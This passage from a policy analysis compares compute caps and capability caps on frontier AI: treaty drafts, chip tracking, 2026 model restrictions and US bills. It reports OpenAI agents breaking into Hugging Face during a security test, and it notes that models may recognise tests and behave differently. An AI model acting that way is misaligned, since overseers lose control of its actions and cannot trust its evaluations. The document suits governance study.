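Some of the most detailed work on caps comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, whose researchers think developers are not on track to make superintelligent AI safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty article by article. The United States and China would lead it, and either could veto changes to its limits. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

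| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Developers need no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers hand over their code, data and plans, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Governments forbid the run, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training | Governments forbid it |

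The limit on further training applies to changes developers make after a model's initial training, and to all new training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many are open-weight, so governments could not stop people from running them, but they could try to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

A developer with hidden chips could ignore these limits. Governments would therefore have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can enter. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

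Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because that many would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small private cluster could do modest experiments, but would take years to exceed the main limit.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Once the chips were running, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun samples of the declared work to check whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Chips must constantly exchange huge amounts of data to train a model together, but far less to answer customers' questions, so slow connections would hamper training with little harm to the service customers receive.

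The draft also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading a training run over many sites. Governments would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, which may be few enough to make this feasible. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal, but the restrictions would still require a far deeper commitment than any of the narrow bans.

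### Why DeepSeek-V3 would break the limit

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, in December 2024. Its size shows how low the main limit is. Engineers usually estimate the computation in a training run by multiplying three numbers:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the prediction. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so only those 37 billion count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

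6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than three times the limit. To comply, DeepSeek would have had to stop after about 4.5 trillion tokens or train a smaller model.

Even GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, took about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (Bhatia, 2026). The limit would not return companies to the quality of 2022, because developers now get much more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the computation used to train the leading models of 2025 to leave a margin for such improvements. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

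### How high other proposals set the cap

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international rules on AI hardware. Only four specify a limit on training: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

The effect of each limit depends on how much computation developers already use. Bhatia puts the training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, almost fifty times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

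| Proposal | Forbids training above | Limit compared with GPT-6 Astra | Requires monitoring or a licence above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | About a thousandth | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | About a hundredth | No level given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | Slightly higher | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Slightly higher | 10^25 FLOP |

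A cap at 10^27 would have let OpenAI train GPT-6 Astra. It would take no existing product off the market, and when governments signed it, it might cost the industry little more than a narrow ban. The claim that caps cost too much is therefore mainly true of caps set well below the computation used to train current models.

A high cap would not stay cheap for long. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest run will use about five times the computation allowed by a 10^27 limit by late 2027, and 25 times a year later. Companies planning those runs know this, so they would probably oppose the cap now.

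### What a strict cap would cost

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so AI companies would not lose their current revenue when it took effect. The combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from a yearly rate of about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion in late summer, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), which summarises an annual report by the investor Nathan Benaich.

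Companies would immediately lose any unfinished training run above the cap, along with what they had spent on it. They could no longer make large updates to the models they sell, and many of their researchers would have to find other work. But they could use their training chips to serve more customers, which would make up for some of the loss.

Under a cap, AI companies would also still owe money for data centres. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed leases worth about $530 billion. The company plans to expand from 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 to more than 15 in 2028. Existing models might attract enough new customers to use some of that capacity, but a company that leased it expecting its models to keep improving would be unlikely to need all of it. If the company could not pay, its landlords and lenders would share the loss.

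Most of the cost would come later, in lost products and growth. Suppose better AI would have added half a percentage point a year to growth in an economy of $30 trillion. After ten years under a cap, the economy would produce about 5 per cent less than it could have, or $1.5 trillion a year at today's size. The half point is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much growth future models would bring. But Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, and even a small yearly loss would add up to a large one over that time.

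Share prices would fall as soon as a strict cap looked likely, because they reflect the profits that investors expect. This would happen even if the lost growth were spread over decades. Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion in August 2025. If a cap had cut that by a quarter, shareholders would have lost $1 trillion before customers noticed any difference. A government would face much of the political backlash over the lost growth in the first week.

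The immediate cost could also be much higher if inspection worked badly. Under the draft, owners must switch off their chips whenever inspectors can't be confident about what the chips are doing. Customers would then lose access to existing models too. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chips that can report securely on their own work, so at first the system would depend on people and cameras inside the data centres.

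The United States would bear most of the burden of a cap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The inspections would reach well beyond the companies that build the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Everyone else with more than 16 H100s would also have to register them, admit inspectors and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip.

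### The costs the authors concede, and their reply

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up useful AI and the American lead, and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They also accept that inspectors might leak secrets and that a government could abuse its new powers to track chips and researchers. They argue, however, that a race to superintelligence is worse on every count that matters to them. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, and no other industry is allowed to run a risk like that. They also think a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it, which they consider a greater threat to freedom than inspections.

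In a talk a few months earlier, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared AI with the CFCs that the Montreal Protocol restricted. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion at the time of the treaty, and Scher guessed that the AI industry was roughly thirty times as large. OpenAI and Anthropic alone now have annual sales about ten times the size of the whole CFC market, before allowing for inflation. Companies also had substitutes for CFCs, but they have none for a more capable model.

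Scher thinks one difference from nuclear weapons makes agreement on AI easier. Nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its enemies, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner along with everyone else. A government that believed this would not care much about the revenue it lost by agreeing, because otherwise nobody would be alive to earn it.

A government that fears superintelligence would not be safe if it stopped only its own companies, because a rival's superintelligence would be just as deadly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If two governments were both frightened enough to want a joint halt, inspections could reassure each that the other was complying. Inspections would not help if one government thought the danger was small, or thought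 a 90 per cent chance of dominating the world was worth a 10 per cent chance of destroying it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. The argument for a cap is sound if superintelligence would be that dangerous, but the governments that would have to pay for the cap don't yet believe that it would be.

### Checking compliance by counting chips

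A cap on training compute is easier to check than most of the narrow bans, at least for chips that factories have not yet shipped. Outsiders can count factories and data centres, but they can't see whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore record nearly every new AI chip.

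Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify most of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Whether such hidden clusters matter depends on the cap. The times below use the same assumptions about chip speed as Scher and colleagues:

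| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Chance of detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 320 years | Very low |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years | Low |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3 years | Good, unless the owner hides it well |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 4 months | High, though not certain |

A cap at 10^24 would require inspectors to find clusters that are nearly impossible to see, while one at 10^27 would require finding only very large sites. The strictest cap is therefore the most expensive and the hardest to check. Miotti and colleagues also limit the speed of a cluster to 10^19 operations a second, about the speed of 10,000 H100s, so their rule roughly matches what satellites can detect.

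Smuggling makes a cap on training computation harder to enforce. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At the 2025 price, $3 billion would buy nearly 100,000 H100s. The buyers have probably spread the chips over many sites, but a government that wanted a secret cluster could start building one with them.

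The draft lets members demand an inspection of a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the council that approves these inspections decides by consensus and would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would have to rely heavily on its spies. Scher admits that both might secretly hold back some chips before the inspectors arrived, and regards small data centres and secret research as the plan's weak points.

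A country could also leave the treaty openly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the world's largest data centre at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. It could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than two hours. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade to rebuild them, which would give others time to respond. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the use of existing AI. As a last resort, their treaty lets members act to disrupt a violator's AI projects, and Scher gives the 2025 airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. An assessment of the cap should include the risk of a war over a data centre, which would not appear in any company's accounts.

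### What a cap would prevent

A cap would apply before anyone had a dangerous model to misuse, so governments would not have to work out what users intend. This timing matters most for open-weight models. If developers never trained a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, nobody could download one and remove its safeguards.

A cap could also prevent accidents inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal security test, so a rule about what companies may sell would have applied too late to prevent this. If a cap had kept OpenAI from training such capable models, the agents would probably have lacked the skill to do it.

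A cap on training computation would not prevent many of the harms that the narrow bans target. A town can rate its residents, and an army can build a drone that picks its own targets, using models trained with far less than 10^24 FLOP. A government could hand its nuclear launch decisions to a program that involves no training. Governments that adopted a cap would therefore still need rules on how people use AI.

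### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra needs 10^27 FLOP today, an equally capable one would need only 10^24 FLOP after a little over six years at the slow rate, or less than two at the fast rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would make more small clusters worth hiding.

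Limiting computation might slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need computation to test their ideas. To estimate by how much, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogued 36 advances used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and worked out from the original papers how much computation the experiments took. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight H100s at a time. A quarter required almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

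The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop in 2017. Researchers could repeat that work 250 times before reaching even the level at which the draft treaty requires monitoring. Yet Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed to reach a given ability about sevenfold.

The study probably overstates how much research could continue under a cap, because published papers leave out failed experiments. It may also understate this, since researchers with less computation would learn to use it more carefully. It does not cover the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or most of the training done after a model's initial run. Experiments are also getting bigger. If past trends continue to 2028, the typical advance that needs substantial computation will take about 10^24 FLOP,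 and a cap would then hold back more such advances. For now, the results suggest that a cap alone would leave much of this progress unaffected, so Scher and colleagues have good reason to propose restricting research as well, although the research restrictions are among the parts of their proposal they are least sure anyone can verify.

### Existing models and longer running times

The draft's limits apply to training, meaning any process that changes a model's parameters. They do not apply to the use of a finished model, and developers can improve its results considerably without changing its parameters. PyTorchKR describes a test of GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, on 100 programming problems. With its parameters fixed throughout, the model solved 52.5 per cent at first and 65.5 per cent after the testers changed its tools, the information it received and the feedback on its work.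 Models that reason step by step also tend to do better when they run for longer, and a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once.

When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much. The draft could therefore let people keep using those models, which makes the plan affordable in the short run. That judgement is harder to defend now. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists AI building AI among the year's main themes. If existing models can find better training methods by themselves, inspectors would need to know what the models were working on, as well as interview people, to enforce the research limits. That would mean monitoring the business that earns the $105 billion.

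Checking who runs a model is far harder than checking who trains one. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run a copy. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and no one knows how to prove to another country that a developer has deleted them all. A treaty signed after developers had trained a catastrophically dangerous model could at best limit its use.

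### Keeping the option of a cap

Governments that think a cap is too expensive today might want one later. *The Closing Window* examines how they could lose that option and sorts the causes by how easily governments could undo them. Governments can reverse a refusal to admit inspectors, or reduce the political influence of AI companies. They would struggle to track down chips that had spread around the world, or to end an economy's dependence on AI. Better algorithms and dangerous models are almost impossible to take back.

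Total AI computing capacity has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. *The Closing Window* warns that companies keep publishing better ways to train one model across distant sites. A cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but 100 such clusters working together could do it in about a week if they lost no time exchanging data.

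The paper recommends several steps that would cost much less than a cap. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy chips, and keep chip factories concentrated in a few countries. They could also require developers to report what their models can do, and start exchanging such information with rivals. Chip makers would lose some sales, and foreign buyers might object to hardware that reports its location to another government. But AI companies could keep training and selling their models, so the revenue at stake would be closer to that under a narrow ban than under a strict cap.

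Nobody can say how long these steps would keep the option open. *The Closing Window* concedes that governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it, so it recommends acting early. That advice is reasonable for chip tracking, which would help governments enforce existing export controls even if they never adopted a cap. It is harder to follow for the cap itself, because a government that acts early has to give up the revenue before it has clear evidence of the danger.

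## Blocking AI models for what they are able to do

A capability cap, unlike a compute cap, relies on tests of the model itself and blocks only models found to be dangerous. Most models would pass, but a developer whose model failed could lose everything it hoped to earn from that model.

### From a dangerous ability to a blocked model

The rule-maker starts by naming an ability. For instance, OpenAI explained in 2026 that it calls a model's hacking skill "Critical" if the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

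Testers then need tasks that measure that ability and a result that counts as reaching the threshold. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI tested it on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the Critical threshold.

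If a model crosses the threshold, the developer can add safeguards, such as filters, a restricted list of customers or tighter security around the weights. Somebody then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and the rule blocks the model only if they are not.

The cost of a capability cap depends largely on whether the regulator makes an exception for models with safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying abilities, but *Behold Mythos!* explains that Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners, while it sold Fable 5 to ordinary subscribers with extra safeguards. If a regulator accepts such safeguards, the developer keeps its market, though the model will wrongly refuse some requests. For open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, a capability cap is close to a ban on publishing.

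### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies accepted the idea of a capability cap at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. They promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a risk below the intolerable level, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

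*Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, points out that each company would decide for itself which risks were intolerable. Governments were supposed to go further. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for models that could help people build biological or chemical weapons.

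Two years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers still had no consensus on the state of the art in measuring such risks, partly because a general-purpose model works in too many settings for anyone to list all the ways it might fail. Rules in Europe and California, like the Seoul commitments, call for developers to assess severe risks but mostly leave the method to them.

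The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite the Seoul commitments as evidence that major AI companies accept the need for red lines. The companies did accept that some models should not be built or released. But a company that picks its own threshold, tests its own model and can change the rule later has given up very little. Its competitors may also have picked a different threshold.

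### OpenAI's promise to halt development

OpenAI had written rules of this kind before Seoul. Under its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company scored each model's risk after accounting for safeguards. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below, so it had to stop developing any model that remained "critical".

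OpenAI later reduced the levels to two, High and Critical. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI also promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified what safeguards would be sufficient. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The strictness of the promise therefore depends on the standard OpenAI's leaders set.

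In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company paused training for two weeks and put its larger run on hold after both this finding and the break-in at Hugging Face.

So the threshold probably had some effect, although the Hugging Face incident might have led to the same pause without it. OpenAI released Astra later in the year. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by then the company had begun rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Most of the framework dated from 2023, so OpenAI had good reasons to update it. But outsiders can't put much trust in a limit that a company can rewrite when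 its models reach it.

### Models held back in 2026

Concern about what models could do delayed several other products in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published a model's safety documentation without selling the model. Selected partners used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in existing software before attackers had similar tools. By June Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the public.

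On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and would have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut off both models for everyone.

Officials feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards. They first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic restored full access on 1 July after adding safeguards, and agreed to let the government test future models before release.

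OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family was restricted next. At the government's request, OpenAI launched it on 26 June for only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The restriction covered the two cheaper models as well as Sol. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. OpenAI had complied with the request but said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems.

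These cases count against the claim that governments will never block valuable models because too much revenue is at stake. The United States held back its two leading developers' newest models within a single month. However, these restrictions were much easier to accept than a lasting international ban would be, because both lasted less than three weeks and the government imposed them on its own companies without having to negotiate with a rival.

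The restrictions also did not follow a known capability threshold. The government restricted GPT-5.6 Sol even though OpenAI had rated it below OpenAI's own Critical level for hacking. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that President Trump now decides when companies may release advanced models, though his executive order of 2 June said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for these models but kept it secret.

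A developer can't prepare for a standard it has never seen, and officials could use a secret standard to reward friends or punish critics. The Center for American Progress's concern would apply to any government with the same powers, though the liberal think tank had political reasons to distrust this administration. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and let companies challenge the decision in court.

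### What a block costs

A developer whose model earns $10 billion a year could lose about $520 million if a government took the model off sale for 19 days, as happened with Fable 5. That is 26 times the $20 million a year that a ban on social scoring would cost the same imaginary developer. The real loss would be smaller if customers switched to the developer's older models, and larger if they moved to a competitor and stayed.

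Delay is especially expensive because models go out of date quickly. Suppose a model has four months before a rival releases something better. A three-week review would use up about a sixth of that time, and a 60-day review would use up half.

Testing costs far less than blocking. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on an Nvidia A100 chip for automated attempts to get around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At $2 an hour, this would have cost about $1.4 million, not counting staff and outside testers. A capability cap can therefore be fairly cheap for a company whose models pass quickly. Investors still have to allow for the chance that a model fails, and Bove notes that the government's power to switch off Anthropic's models created uncertainty for the company's plans to sell shares.

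Blocking a model because it can hack browsers also hurts customers, who can't use it to find holes in their own software. If attackers already have a comparable model, the block could leave everyone less safe.

### How New York's RAISE Act lost its ban

New York nearly put this kind of rule into law. The RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy an advanced model if that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or certain crimes that a model committed largely by itself. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

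Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul asked for it to be scaled back. She signed it in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to pass her changes the following year. The revised law does not ban deploying dangerous models, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

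Legislators dropped the provision that could have taken a product off the market and kept the reporting duties, as one would expect from the economic argument. Cost was not the only consideration. Hochul wanted New York's rules to resemble California's, and developers could reasonably object that nobody knew how a court would interpret "unreasonable risk".

### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals for regulating advanced AI. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and in what happens if the government does nothing:

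| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Main control on release | The government must approve each advanced model first | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
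| Limits on the pace of development | No | Yes | No |

Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until officials approve it, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act instead requires officials to find a reason before they intervene. It would cost companies less, but without binding standards, companies would have more room to argue that their models were safe enough.

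According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the frontier AI laws of New York, California and Illinois. The revised bill and the other two leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, with civil penalties for companies that break its rules.

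The SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of AI development are new. Under the Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow or what goes into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the government ban fully automated AI research, which would give legal force to part of the red line on self-improvement.

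Suppose the regulator measured ability by the longest software task a model could finish half the time, and let that length double once a year. A company whose best model managed 16-hour tasks could not go beyond 32-hour tasks until the following year. Outsiders would have more time to study each generation before the next. But the same model could improve much faster at hacking or biology, so the regulator would need several measures. A limit on development inputs would be easier to check, but it would amount to a compute cap if computation were one of those inputs.

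Such a limit would leave current products on sale and hold back future ones. If it applied only to American companies, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months, or about July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

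Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Maura Barrett (2026) reported in September in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A permanent ban is the strictest kind of capability cap, because no safeguard would be enough to lift it. It would not necessarily take any current product off sale, but it would prohibit what several leading companies say they are trying to build.

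### What the White House accord and the Paris Call leave out

The leading American developers have also signed the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor can discover that a company has ignored its own framework. But the measures announced so far do not name any ability that would keep a model off the market, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

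The Paris declaration of 9 November, also known as the Paris Call, has a similar gap. Its signatories promised common evaluation methods but set no common limit on risk and no deadlines. Two companies could run the same test, get the same result and reach opposite decisions about release. Both texts would make a capability cap easier to introduce later, because regulators would already have auditors and tests. For now, the companies give up little, because neither text sets a point at which they must stop.

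### Abilities that tests miss

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. OpenAI acknowledged this about GPT-5.6, noting that its thresholds could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

Suppose a model can complete a certain attack in one attempt out of 200. Testers who make 50 attempts have a 78 per cent chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99 per cent chance of at least one. More testing helps, but attackers can keep trying for years after release, with better tools than the testers had. Some models may also recognise a test and behave differently, as the dispute over Mythos 5 showed.

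A regulator can allow for this by setting the threshold below the level it considers dangerous. It would then block more models that are harmless, and their developers would lose sales. A cautious capability cap therefore costs more than you would expect from the number of dangerous models alone.

### Who chooses the threshold

Companies know their own models best but also lose the most money when a threshold is strict. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that the government should set binding standards, because technology companies had repeatedly shown they could not be trusted to write their own.

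A month later Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft could make dangerous models legally harder to block than they are today.

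Anthropic had reason to want clear limits on the government's power after losing access to its own newest models in June. Its threshold also describes the harm people care about, unlike a score on a hacking test. But officials would have to show how much harm a model was likely to cause before it had caused any, and Jackson and colleagues found no agreed way to do that. If a model raised the yearly chance of a deadly attack from 1 to 2 per cent, a court might not accept that it "threatened" 50 lives. A threshold based on ability is easier to apply, though it will sometimes block models that would have done no harm.

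### Models that stay inside the company

A rule about release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and it does nothing about other models that a company keeps for itself. *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of the model from 24 February 2026. The company did not announce the model until April. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

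Blocking only a model's release would deprive the developer of revenue and customers of the product, but the company could still use the model to write code and help train its successor. That successor might be more dangerous, and fewer outsiders would have had a chance to study the model that helped build it.

The SAFE AI Act would address this by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as the September letter also urged. As written, OpenAI's promise about Critical models goes further, because it applies during training. Both approaches need people inside the company who can see the test results and have the authority to stop the work. A foreign government would probably trust such a rule only if its own inspectors had similar access, which would mean developers letting a rival state examine their most valuable unreleased products.
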